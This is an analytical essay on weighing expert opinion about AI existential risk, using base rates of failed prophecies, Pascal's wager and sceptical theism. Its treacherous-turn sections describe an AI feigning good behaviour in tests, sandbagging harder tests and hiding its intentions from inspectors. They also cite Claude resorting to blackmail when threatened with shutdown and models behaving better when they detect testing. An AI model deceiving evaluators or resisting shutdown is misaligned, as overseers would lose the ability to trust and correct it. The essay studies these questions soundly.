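Someone who switches to a view after years in a field gives better evidence for it than someone who always held it, since selection into the field can't explain a belief acquired later. Bennington (2020), in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, argues that an expert's change of mind can carry extra weight if it seems to rest on evidence and shows no sign of bias. One of Bennington's examples is the physicist Richard Muller, who doubted that the climate was warming but later concluded that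 it was, and that humans were the main cause.

Willingness to suffer for a new belief is harder to interpret. Bennington discusses the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, who has damaged his reputation by claiming that a piece of an alien craft may have reached our solar system. Loeb may accept the damage because he has good evidence, but he may also enjoy the attention.

The best-known converts on AI risk are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Bengio also came to think that human-level AI might be much closer than he had expected, and began to work on safety. Both men had chosen to spend their careers building neural networks and were now warning about the results, so the builders' filter can't explain their worry.

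But they had spent their careers studying neural networks, not AI risk. Their change of mind is good evidence that language models improved faster than two leading builders had expected, and much weaker evidence that long study of AI risk leads people to worry. The two are also old colleagues who were reacting to the same systems, so their changes of mind are not fully independent evidence.

Several of the concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 debate moved in the other direction, lowering their estimates, though not always because of the sceptics' arguments. The blogger at Deep Dish is a clearer case, but he is not an AI researcher, and he describes part of his argument as "more like a strong hunch". After the discussion he accepted that a machine able to think extremely fast would have a large advantage over people, which moved him partway back to his earlier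 view.

Famous converts are an unrepresentative sample of experts, because most people hear about a change of mind only when it makes the news. A pioneer who comes to fear his own invention is more newsworthy than a professor who looks into AI risk and remains unconvinced. A safety researcher who gradually stops worrying may take another job without attracting attention. If ten eminent researchers became worried and ten stopped worrying, the public might hear about eight of the first group and one of the second.

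We can avoid this problem by choosing the people before we know whether they will change their minds. Of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, two became worried and LeCun did not. Three people is a tiny sample, but LEAP, the institute's expert panel, is larger. When its members rated AI's effect on society a second time, some gave much higher ratings than before and others much lower. That question was about the size of AI's effects, not the danger, but asking the same panel about risk repeatedly would show how common conversion is in each direction.

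### Where the comparison breaks down

Self-selection happens in every field. Most cardiologists believed in medicine before they went to medical school, but nobody thinks this discredits what they say about a heart drug. Researchers have compared patients who were given the drug with patients who weren't, so the case for it doesn't depend on cardiologists' opinions. Philosophers of religion cannot test their central claim in this way, so it matters a great deal who enters their field.

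AI-risk researchers are somewhere in between. The systems exist, and anyone with access can test whether they lie to their users or try to avoid being shut down. In one test that the Deep Dish blogger discusses, Anthropic's model Claude resorted to blackmail when engineers threatened to shut it down. He thinks this shows very little, because the researchers had prompted Claude to play a part. Someone who agrees with him can rerun the test without the prompt, and the result will not depend on why the tester entered the field.

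Nobody can yet test a superintelligence, so claims about what one would do rest mostly on argument. Sempere notes that many of the original arguments were about machines quite unlike today's, and he isn't sure which of the old worries still apply. But he also expects that dangers which become severe in very powerful systems may appear earlier in milder forms. If he is right, researchers can look for those forms now, and failing to find them would be evidence against the worry. Worried researchers may still choose tests likely to produce alarming results, and companies may choose reassuring ones, so it would help if each side ran the other's tests.

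## Failed prophecies as a base rate

Nobody can test a superintelligence yet, but anyone can look up what happened after earlier announcements that the world was about to change. Briggs (2022), in *The AI messiah*, imagines a man who announces that God is coming to earth, maybe in 200 years but maybe in 20. If people prepare properly they will have heaven on earth, and if they don't they will die, or worse. Briggs thinks that most arguments for large investments in AI alignment have the same form. He gives arguments of this form almost no weight, because people have made many such claims and all of them have been wrong so far. In steps:

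1. People have often announced that some event would soon end or transform the world.
2. Every such announcement whose date has passed was wrong.
3. The forecast of superintelligence is an announcement of the same kind.
4. Nothing we know about it makes it much more likely to be true than the others were.
5. So it is probably wrong too.

This argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives, unlike the claim that the belief is a religion. It would also explain why surveys of worried experts barely change Briggs's mind, since he thinks people who deferred to the leading believers in past cases went wrong.

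### What 200 failures are worth

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for records like this one. If something has succeeded s times in n attempts, then:

P(the next attempt succeeds) = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession assumes that every attempt has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first attempt every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. If we take 200 as a round number of failed prophecies, with no successes, the rule gives the next prophecy a 1/202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5 percent.

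A reader who knows only that the new prophecy belongs with the other 200 should start with odds of 1 to 201. If she then finds evidence that is 20 times likelier if the prophecy is true than if it is false, her odds rise to 20 to 201, a probability of about 9 percent. Evidence 201 times likelier would bring her to 50 percent. So the record of failure means that she needs fairly strong evidence, but it doesn't show that such evidence is missing. The fourth step has to show that with a separate argument.

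According to one of the replies to Briggs, we should take the man very seriously if he could show that prayer works for anyone who learns the rituals, that companies already earn billions from it, and that it works better every year. AI systems do work, earn billions and keep improving. That leaves open how much likelier these facts are if superintelligence is coming than if it isn't. LeCun would presumably say not much, since he thinks language models are a dead end. The believers' sincerity and urgency have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because the failed prophets had plenty of both.

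The 0.5 percent figure is itself less certain than it looks. If 1.5 percent of prophecies came true in the long run, 200 failures in a row would still happen about 5 percent of the time, and they would be certain if prophecies never came true. The 200 prophecies are also not independent. Another reader asked Briggs how many separate messianic claims there are, given that Christianity is by far their biggest source. If the 200 count as only 20 independent prophecies, the rule gives 1/22, or 4.5 percent, and the same evidence raises that to 49 percent instead of 9 percent.

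Using failed prophecies as a base rate also assumes that the chance of success never changes. Someone who had counted 200 failed flying machines by 1903 would have given the Wright brothers a half-percent chance of success, although engines had improved a great deal since the first attempts. *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, a reply to a writer who thought it unlikely that we live in a special time, makes a similar point about disasters. The chance of an asteroid strike is about the same in every century. If humans have existed for 300,000 years, someone who lives for 100 has about a 0.03 percent chance of seeing the largest strike in that whole period. But new weapons capable of destroying civilisation were far more likely to appear in the twentieth century than in a century of the Stone Age. A constant chance is reasonable for prophecies that take a date from scripture, because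 technology doesn't make them any more likely to be right, but it is a poor assumption for a machine that engineers are trying to build.

### Choosing the past cases

Critics of the Singularity had made the base-rate argument on an online forum long before Briggs did. One of them wrote that beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and in almost omnipotent beings had a success rate of zero. He invited readers to find a class of past cases that would make superhuman AI look probable. Yudkowsky replied that the critic's scepticism could itself be classed with beliefs that the future will be just like the past, which also have a success rate of zero. He called this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". Others pointed out that the Industrial Revolution had brought about a new world.

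Briggs's readers made the same kind of argument with better examples. In 1942 a physicist could have warned that atomic weapons were coming, without knowing when, and that humanity might not survive them. In January 2020 a doctor could have warned that a new disease would kill millions unless the authorities locked down a province. An Aztec ruler in 1519 had good reason to distrust priests who made predictions, but the strangers who had landed on the coast still destroyed his empire. Briggs answered that his reference class didn't cover all great changes, only claims that a godlike creature is coming and that people will enjoy heaven on earth if they prepare and perish if they don't. He later added that his argument should not make anyone complacent about AI.

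These examples show that a warning of upheaval can be right, but they can't supply a base rate, because the people who offered them chose them for being right. A base rate needs a list that is complete or was compiled without regard to the outcome, and few such lists exist. According to *How climate alarmists fuel climate denial* (2021), an opinion piece in Daily Friend, Wikipedia lists 190 forecasts of the apocalypse and 53 predictions of the Second Coming, 48 of them for dates that have passed.

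The best count of secular warnings covers only climate change. Rode and Fischbeck (2021) reviewed forecasts of climate catastrophe in *Apocalypse now*. *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (Michie, 2021) reports that they found 79 such forecasts made since 1970, and that all 48 whose dates had passed by the end of 2020 were wrong.

| Past cases | Dates passed | Came true | Laplace's rule gives |
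|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the Second Coming | 48 | 0 | 2% |
| Forecasts of climate apocalypse | 48 | 0 | 2% |
| Human-level AI by a date before 2012, in Armstrong and Sotala's collection | 15 | 0 | 6% |
| Secular catastrophe warnings of all kinds | No count | – | – |
| Technologies that many working specialists called feasible | No count | – | – |

The first two rows are identical by coincidence. Hardly anyone thinks the Second Coming and climate change are equally well supported, so the table also shows how much evidence a base rate leaves out.

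*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by a student of philosophy and religious studies, argues that climate scientists deserve trust because they have a sound method and a good record, whereas AI researchers have repeatedly promised too much. It cites a review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all of which correctly projected warming and 10 of which got the rate about right. For AI, it cites a 1973 British report on the field's disappointments and a Japanese project that began in 1981, cost $850 million and ended in 1992 "with a whimper". It concludes that the philosopher Toby Ord was wrong to give AI a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century and climate change only 0.1 percent.

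A reader who had worked on climate for almost ten years objected that this compares two different things. Many of the intermediate predictions of climate science have come true, but so have many predictions about the speed of AI progress, and in neither field has the apocalypse arrived. I think the table supports him. We should compare climate models with forecasts of what the next AI systems will do, which have a mixed record, and compare the failed dates for human-level machines with the matching climate figure, which is 48 failures out of 48. Another reader asked whether the scientist who proposed the greenhouse effect in 1824, long before the planet had warmed, was more a prophet than a scientist. The student accepted that recent forecasts which underestimated AI made the risk somewhat more credible, but still would not rank AI above climate change until AGI existed, a standard that no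 warning about AGI could meet in time to be useful.

The two empty rows matter most because they probably cover the predictions most similar to the AI forecast. Anyone counting all secular warnings would have to decide how to classify those that led people to prevent the predicted harm. In 1974 chemists warned that certain gases in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in 1987 to cut production, and the worst damage never happened, so someone listing failed doomsday predictions might include this one.

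Counting technologies that specialists called feasible is even harder. Physicists were right about the atomic bomb and have so far been too optimistic about when fusion power would arrive. But calling a technology feasible sets no deadline, so the prediction hasn't failed just because the technology hasn't arrived yet. The closest thing to a count is Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list, which a panel judged less than half right, but it came from two futurists rather than a body of specialists.

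The choice of reference class therefore determines the estimate. Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the right class for AGI is the religious one, with a rate of 0.5 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it is the specialists' class, with a rate of 40 percent (an invented figure, since nobody has the real one). Her starting estimate is then 8.4 percent, and 8 percentage points of that come from the class she thinks is probably wrong.

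Yudkowsky proposed a useful limit on the use of base rates. They work very well, he said, when there are a dozen past cases that differ from the new one no more than they differ from each other, as with how long Christmas shopping takes. Predictions of the Second Coming pass this test because they share a source and a way of arriving at dates, and the next one will be like the last. A forecast of AGI based on test results and computing trends differs from them in the respect that made them fail. It isn't a close match for the atomic bomb either, since by 1942 physicists knew how a bomb would work.

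### Forecasts that nobody could survive to confirm

The base-rate argument has a problem with forecasts of human extinction, because if one had ever come true, nobody would be here to count it. Rode and Fischbeck describe apocalyptic forecasts as "observed only in their failure". The record will therefore contain only failures, whether the forecasters are hopeless or quite good. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* contains a version of this objection and a later note of worry that it is "too clever".

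Survival may well be evidence even for someone who could not have observed anything else. Suppose a man is forced to play Russian roulette 20 times, spinning the cylinder before each shot, without knowing whether the gun has one bullet in its six chambers or none. If he survives, he should conclude that the gun is probably empty, because he would have had only a 2.6 percent chance of surviving if it was loaded.

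It is harder to say whether this applies to us, since we were born after most of the earlier dangers had passed. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that catastrophes we could not have observed, which they call the "anthropic shadow", make the past look safer than it was. Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that they do not bias estimates in this way.

The base-rate argument doesn't depend much on who is right. Most of the failed prophecies were not about extinction, and people would have been alive to see an event like the Second Coming. If the objection does succeed against extinction forecasts, it only removes their failures from the evidence, and gives no reason to think that the next such forecast is right.

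The objection that no one would survive to record a correct prophecy doesn't excuse failed predictions of AGI by a certain date. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. People were still around in 1985 to see that machines couldn't, and they would have been around to see it if machines could. The objection would apply only if AGI would have killed everyone at once, so that we could only live in a world where Simon was wrong. But we can examine the computers of 1985, and they were nowhere near AGI. The same is true of every missed date since then, so these failures count in full toward the base rate.

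### When the flying saucers did not come

Critics of AI forecasters often suspect that a missed date will only make the forecasters more fervent. The critics usually cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

Dorothy Martin, a housewife who lived near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials were sending her messages. They told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologist Leon Festinger, his colleagues and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. No saucers came. Early on the 21st, Martin received a new message saying that her group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the psychologists' book, *When Prophecy Fails*, followers who had avoided publicity now called newspapers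 and looked for converts. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, the idea that people find it uncomfortable to hold beliefs that clash and try to reduce the discomfort. In his account, winning converts reassured the believers that they had been right.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses Festinger's recently unsealed papers to argue that the central claims of *When Prophecy Fails* are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months. The book reports that none of the more than fifty editors and publishers who received a letter about the flood published it, but Kelly found the letter in the September 1954 issue of a magazine.

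The researchers also interfered. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". After the saucers failed to appear, Riecken mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. She wrote the message about the light only after he came back and announced that his doubts had gone. Within months the group had dissolved, and Martin was telling a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. None of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends the prophecy.

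Kelly adds that later studies of other groups after failed prophecies, including Pentecostals and Jehovah's Witnesses, generally didn't find the surge in recruiting that the book would lead readers to expect. He also thinks scholars have overestimated how often religious movements survive a failed prophecy, because the ones that collapse leave less evidence to study.

In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas said that Kelly's focus on recruiting seemed narrow, and that Kelly might have paid more attention to how Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. Gulyas also doubts that the study's flaws weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance much, since it has other support.

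Kelly's evidence of interference is hard to dismiss, since much of it comes from the researchers' own notes. The remaining disagreement is about which belief was supposed to survive. The belief in a flood on 21 December ended quickly, but the belief that extraterrestrials were in contact with Martin lasted for the rest of her life. Someone who predicts superintelligence in 2027, sees nothing happen, and still expects it later will also have kept a general belief after a specific prediction failed. Whether that is reasonable depends on how strongly the general belief implied the date. The case of Martin's group can't settle that question for anyone else, and it is no longer good evidence that missed dates make people more fervent.

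### Revised and postponed dates

Forecasts of climate doom have put it an average of 20 years away, according to *Oh Dear! Only 20 Years Left* (2024), and about 20 years has long been a popular forecast for AI as well. A forecaster can keep giving a date 20 years away without being evasive. If an event has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, regardless of what happened the year before, the average wait is always 20 years, so an honest forecaster will move the date back by a year every year.

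If an event has a 5 percent chance of happening each year, it has a 64 percent chance of happening within 20 years and only a 4.6 percent chance of not happening within 60. A forecaster who has been saying the event is twenty years away for 60 years, with no new evidence in favour, should have concluded some time ago that 5 percent was too high.

Prophets usually postpone a predicted event because the original date has passed. In the AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, the predicted dates moved much earlier between 2022 and 2024. These forecasts could still be wrong, and enthusiasm as well as evidence can lead experts to predict earlier dates.

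When an individual forecaster changes a prediction, the timing and the explanation help show whether he has revised it or postponed it. Suppose someone predicts AGI by 2030 because the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete keeps doubling every few months. If the doubling slows in 2028 and he moves his date back that year, he has revised his forecast. Waiting until 2030 and then saying that task length was never important would be postponing it. Martin's explanation, that the group's light had saved the world, was of the second kind. She could have given it after any uneventful night, and nobody could check it.

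When a forecaster revises a missed date, he should also lose some confidence in the theory behind it. If he offers the new date with the same confidence as the old one, he has ignored the evidence from the miss. Suppose he thought in 2026 that two theories of AI progress were equally likely. Under the first, AGI had an 80 percent chance of arriving by 2030, and under the second, 10 percent. The chance of 2030 passing without AGI was therefore 20 percent under the first theory and 90 percent under the second, so if it does, his credence in the first should fall from 50 percent to 18. Suppose he then adjusts the first theory so that it implies an 80 percent chance by 2035, while the second still implies 10 percent for the same years. If that date passes too, his credence in the first should fall to about 5 percent.

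## Two arguments about God applied to AI: hidden reasons and Pascal's wager

Some critics think that predictions of an AI catastrophe can't be shown to be wrong the way a forecast with a date can, because the people who make them have an explanation ready for any evidence that AI is safe. Danaher, who is sympathetic to worries about AI, noticed in 2015 that one such explanation closely resembles a well-known defence of belief in God. Other critics compare the case for AI safety work to Pascal's wager, an argument for acting on a belief that may well be false.

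### Suffering that seems pointless

The philosopher William Rowe imagined a fawn that burns to death in a forest fire, with nobody there to see it. He used the example to argue against the existence of God:

1. An all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would permit suffering only if that was necessary for some greater good, or to prevent something worse.
2. Nobody can think of a good that required the fawn's suffering.
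3. So there probably was no such good.
4. So God probably doesn't exist.

Philosophers call this the evidential problem of evil, because it treats suffering as evidence against God and not as proof that God is impossible.

Sceptical theists answer that the third claim doesn't follow from the second. God would know far more than we do about what is good and what consequences events have, so he could have reasons we cannot grasp, just as a novice at chess often can't see how a grandmaster's move helps to win. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* illustrates the principle with a doctor who drops a needle, looks it over and declares it free of bacteria. The needle would look the same with bacteria on it, so the doctor has learned nothing by looking. Sceptical theists say that the fawn's suffering would likewise seem pointless to us whether or not God had a reason for it.

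Opponents of sceptical theism reply that the same doubt also undermines beliefs that theists want to keep. If God may have hidden reasons for permitting suffering, he may also have hidden reasons for deceiving people about the age of the earth or the afterlife. A believer who finds an injured child tied to a tree could not tell whether a rescue would prevent some greater good. Sceptical theists have answers, such as that God has commanded people to help, but a critic can ask how they know that the command is not also a deception.

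### The treacherous turn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that the first superintelligence might become powerful enough to decide the future of life on Earth. It could have almost any goal, and most goals would give it a reason to acquire resources that people need to survive. An obvious response is to test the AI in a sealed environment, or "box", and release it only after it has behaved well in many trials.

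Bostrom answers with what he calls the treacherous turn, in which a hostile AI that understood the purpose of the trials would behave well until it was too strong for anyone to stop. It might also fail the harder tests on purpose. He even considers an AI that lets its programmers shut it down because it predicts they will build a successor with similar goals. The programmers could inspect its inner workings, but a clever enough AI might expect that and adjust its thinking. Bostrom allows that they might catch it at the moment it first realises that deception would help, though it could quickly hide the realisation.

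Danaher's comparison is between these two replies:

| | Sceptical theism | The treacherous turn |
|---|---|---|
| What people observe | Suffering that seems pointless | An AI that seems benevolent |
| What the critic infers | The suffering is pointless, so there is no God | The AI is benevolent, so it is safe to release |
| Why the inference may fail | God may have reasons beyond our grasp | The AI may have plans beyond our power to detect |

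Both replies point to a mind much more capable than ours as the reason we can't infer how things are from how they seem. Danaher acknowledges that a superintelligence would not be all-powerful or have created the universe, and that the theist explains away bad appearances while Bostrom explains away good ones. But he thinks the similarity remains despite these differences.

### Danaher's dilemma

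Danaher argues that anyone who accepts the treacherous turn has either gone wrong or should be more alarmed than Bostrom is.

Danaher's objection starts from the fact that engineers constantly use a system's past behaviour to predict its future behaviour, which has worked fairly well for AI so far. David Hume pointed out that nobody can prove the sun will rise tomorrow from the fact that it has always risen before. Hume was right, but people sensibly ignore the point in daily life. Danaher suggests that the treacherous turn is Hume's doubt applied only to AI, and that people who rely on it treat a bare possibility as a serious one. If so, AI could still be dangerous, but careful testing would be a reasonable way to find out.

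His case for more alarm is that these possibilities may seem absurd only because we are used to what beings like us can do. If we have no idea how a superintelligence would reason, we can't call any of its possible strategies far-fetched. An AI that is hiding its intelligence might already exist, so people should stop all AI research and hope that it doesn't. AI's benefits could not justify the research, since a benefit today might be part of a plan that harms people later. Danaher adds that this doubt is more reasonable about an AI than about God. If God made everything, everything we see is some evidence of his intentions, whereas a few tests of a confined AI are much weaker evidence of its intentions.

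Danaher doesn't say which side is right, but he did suggest that Watson, the IBM computer that won a television quiz, might already be biding its time. Kaj Sotala objected that people know enough about how such systems work to be confident that none of them can do this yet. In a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Danaher conceded that he had overstated the point. He still thought that developers could build a treacherous AI without noticing, because nobody knows what to look for.

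Sotala's objection weakens the dilemma more than Danaher admits. If Watson was too limited to deceive its makers, its behaving well was strong evidence about it, even if the same behaviour from a superintelligence would be almost worthless as evidence. The treacherous turn therefore makes a test less informative the more likely a hostile AI is to recognise that it is being tested, but it doesn't make all testing useless.

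### What a passed test is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that some AI is hostile. A safe AI would pass a certain test 95 percent of the time, because it sometimes fails by accident. A hostile AI would always pass if it recognised the test, and would pass 10 percent of the time if it didn't. (All the numbers are invented.) If r is the chance that a hostile AI recognises the test, then:

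P(pass, if hostile) = r + 0.1(1 − r)

Bayes' rule gives her new estimate that the AI is hostile:

| Chance that a hostile AI recognises the test | If the AI passes | If the AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3% | 82% |
| 50% | 13% | 69% |
| 90% | 19% | 31% |
| 100% | 21% | 0% |

A pass is very reassuring if a hostile AI could not recognise the test, but that reassurance disappears if it always would. Even then, the reader's estimate of the chance that the AI is hostile never rises much above the 20 percent she started with, and the small rise occurs only because safe AIs sometimes fail by accident. So the treacherous turn can cancel the reassurance from a passed test, but it gives her almost no reason to think that the AI is hostile. Danaher's argument for stopping all research needs some other reason to think so, such as Bostrom's claims about an AI's likely goals.

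Evaluations in 2025 and 2026 found that leading models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave better when they think someone is testing them. That puts today's models between the top and bottom rows. These findings don't show that the models are hostile, since a safe model could recognise a test just as well.

Deception is also a much less mysterious explanation than a divine purpose. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the road. The company's behaviour could be explained without reasons beyond human understanding, because it had something to gain from passing the test and a way to recognise it.

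AI researchers can look for the same conditions. They can make tests harder for a model to tell from ordinary use, compare how it behaves in tests and in the real world, read its written reasoning, and study its internal activity. They can also train a model to hide a goal and see whether colleagues who don't know the goal can find it. Theologians can't test God in these ways. Bostrom warns that a superintelligence might defeat all of these methods, but researchers can at least measure how well they work on weaker systems.

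### Unfalsifiable or only untested

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a harsher comparison with religion in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. (This is Matthew Barnett, not the philosopher who wrote *Belief Dependence*.) They call the method of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, "more theology than science". The three founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the question.

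Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current training methods give AI systems strange goals that only partly overlap with being helpful. They think a chatbot's friendliness is "not very much evidence" against this, because its makers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone could say the same of a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies. He might be generous or planning to poison everyone, but they consider the second explanation implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

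They are right that the mere possibility of a plot is no evidence of one. But people have eaten many cookies from co-workers and very few were poisoned, whereas nobody has any experience with machines more capable than people. A job interview may be a better comparison. Nearly all candidates are polite, including those who will be unpleasant to work with, so a candidate's politeness is weak evidence that he will be pleasant and no evidence that he will be unpleasant.

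Whether the theory is unfalsifiable depends on how its defenders use it. In *Why Skeptical Theists*, Jonback describes an extreme case that Ian Wilks raised against sceptical theism. Suppose someone claims that God made the sun go round the earth. Astronomers have overwhelming evidence against this, but the believer can reply that God might have had some unknown reason for making the evidence misleading. No observation could count against a belief defended this way, and the same would be true of the claim that an AI is hostile and has arranged whatever we find.

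The claim that a particular AI may have behaved well only because it recognised the test is different, because a better-disguised test might settle it even though the original can't, as the road measurements did for Volkswagen. Bostrom's remark that an AI could adjust its thinking under inspection becomes unfalsifiable only if he applies it to every AI, however weak, and every method of inspection.

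Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence. Their examples include Claude's attempt at blackmail, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users after an update, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". If such behaviour makes their theory more likely, its absence has to make the theory less likely, by the rules of probability:

P(theory) = P(theory, if bad behaviour) × P(bad behaviour) + P(theory, if none) × P(no bad behaviour)

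The reader's present estimate is a weighted average of the two estimates she might end up with, so if one is higher, the other must be lower, though the two changes can differ in size. In the 50 percent row of the table, a failure raises her estimate from 20 to 69 percent, while a pass lowers it only to 13. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore consistently treat good behaviour as weak evidence, but they can't dismiss it entirely.

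Barnett and colleagues object that all the examples are human failings rather than alien ones, since Hitler was a person. This is a good objection to using the examples as evidence of alien goals, but it is less reassuring about safety. As a commenter on their essay pointed out, a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness could be dangerous too.

The most important disagreement is about whether anyone will get a warning. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't wipe out humanity. If they are right, AI systems that try to deceive people should do it badly at first, and developers could notice and correct the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares think a method that works on those systems could still fail on the first one able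 to take over, and that people would have only one try.

That last claim is falsifiable, since a superintelligence that could take over and didn't would count strongly against it. But nobody can run that test safely, so critics can fairly ask people who make the claim to say which results from weaker systems would lower their estimates, and by how much.

### Pascal's bet

Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician, did not try to prove that God exists. In notes that he never finished, he argued that believing in God is the best bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets out the possible results like this:

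| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Infinite gain | Some finite result |
| Wager against God | Some finite result | Some finite result |

If p is the probability that God exists, and f is the finite value of having wagered for a God who doesn't exist, then:

expected value of wagering for God = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f = ∞

Wagering against God has a finite expected value, so Pascal concludes that everyone should wager for God. His conclusion is the same whether the probability that God exists is one half or one in a billion, as long as it is above zero.

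The best-known reply is the many-gods objection, that a different god might reserve the infinite reward for members of another religion. Denis Diderot wrote in 1746 that an imam "could reason just as well this way". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* also mentions the possibility of a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. Some of Pascal's defenders suggest betting on the most probable god. That seems sensible, but it requires evidence about which god is most probable, and the wager was supposed to work without it.

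In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, Leben applies the same reasoning to AI. If human extinction is an infinite loss, then any plausible chance that AI will cause it outweighs all of AI's finite benefits, and nobody should build general AI. But Leben adds that humanity might also go extinct without a superintelligence to protect it from some other threat. He concludes that the two infinite losses cancel out, leaving only the finite benefits, and that people should build general AI.

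The losses don't cancel, because infinity minus infinity has no definite value. If both choices have an expected value of minus infinity, expected value can't tell us which is better. The comparison works if we treat extinction as a very large but finite loss L. Let a be the chance of extinction if people build the AI and b the chance if they don't. Building it is then better only if:

benefits of AI > (a − b) × L

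The losses cancel only if a and b are equal. If a is 5 percent and b is 1 percent, the benefits would have to be worth more than 4 percent of the loss from extinction. Leben also leaves out the option of waiting. Even if humanity needs a superintelligence to survive some distant threat, it may not need to build one this decade.

Leben counts only risks above some threshold of plausibility. In 2008 the chemist Otto Rössler sued over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole that destroyed the earth. Physicists thought this extremely unlikely, and they switched the machine on. Leben thinks the risk from AI, unlike Rössler's black hole, may pass the threshold.

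### Vast stakes and small probabilities

Critics who call the case for AI safety Pascalian usually mean that its supporters multiply a tiny probability by an enormous stake. In an example from *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*, a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of gaining 10⁴⁰ has the same expected value as a certain gain of 10²⁰, but hardly anyone would treat the two alike. A thief could exploit someone who did by promising a reward so large that even a minute chance of it seemed worth handing over a wallet. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems*, published in From the New World, criticizes AI-risk campaigning and says that a billion-dollar campaign for Pascal's original wager might be more honest.

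The usual reply is that the probabilities aren't tiny. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes that people sometimes misapply the term to any high-stakes decision, though it also requires very small probabilities. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes asking people who work in AI safety how likely humans are to go extinct in the next decade, and hearing figures such as 10, 20 or 50 percent. Its author's own guess was about 1 percent, roughly the share of people with red hair. People routinely insure against much rarer events. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100 is about 1 in 260.

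A commenter answered that the tiny probability in question is a different one, the chance that the future will contain septillions of people. This affects how we value an attempt to reduce the risk. Suppose a project lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million:

| Whose lives count | Number of people | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Those alive now | 8 billion | 80 |
| A possible future population | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁶ |

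Whether 80 lives are worth the project's cost is an ordinary question about spending. The 10¹⁶ future lives would outweigh almost anything else people could do, but counting them all assumes that a population of that size is certain if people survive the present danger. The charge of Pascalian reasoning fits this second calculation much better than the first. The commenter added that a high risk of extinction makes such a large future population less likely, so people who expect doom have less reason to rely on it.

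The example also shows that a large risk doesn't make every attempt to reduce it worthwhile. The chance of extinction might be 10 percent while one donor's chance of preventing it is minuscule. A government that could lower the risk by one percentage point, however, would save an average of 80 million of the people now alive.

Critics can still object that the figures of several percent are the untested opinions in question. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody has justified such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they also suspect that one common scoring rule encourages high estimates, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. They think an unsure forecaster does best to report the higher end of her range.

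They are only partly right about the scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk of a catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent. Under that rule, she gets the best expected score by reporting the average, 5.05 percent. That is about 50 times the low figure and half the high one, but it is also the probability she assigns to a catastrophe.

The lack of testing is a good reason to distrust a figure of 3 percent, but it doesn't make the risk Pascalian. Suppose a reader thinks there is only a 1 percent chance that the tournament's experts, whose median was 3 percent, are right, and that otherwise there is no risk. Her estimate is then 0.03 percent, or about 1 in 3,300. To get below one in a million, she would have to put the chance that the experts are right below 1 in 30,000. Their lack of a track record can't justify being that sure they are wrong.

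However, she shouldn't give a 1 percent probability to everyone who names a number, because then any mugger could take her wallet by naming a large enough number. The experts deserve more credence than the mugger because they can point to AI systems that exist and are improving, and because they didn't choose their figure to outweigh the money in her wallet.

When a donor compares projects using rough estimates, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and the project that looks best is more likely to be one whose estimate is too high. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse. It is usually worse for speculative projects, so a donor who picks the project with the highest estimate should expect its real benefit to be smaller than estimated.

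The many-gods objection also applies to policies. Like a god who punishes the people who bet on him, a law meant to make AI safer might make it more dangerous, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. If the only case for the law is a one-in-a-sextillion chance that it saves humanity, nobody can show that it is less likely to doom humanity instead. If the risk is several percent, people can at least study how companies responded to earlier rules to judge whether the law would help or harm.
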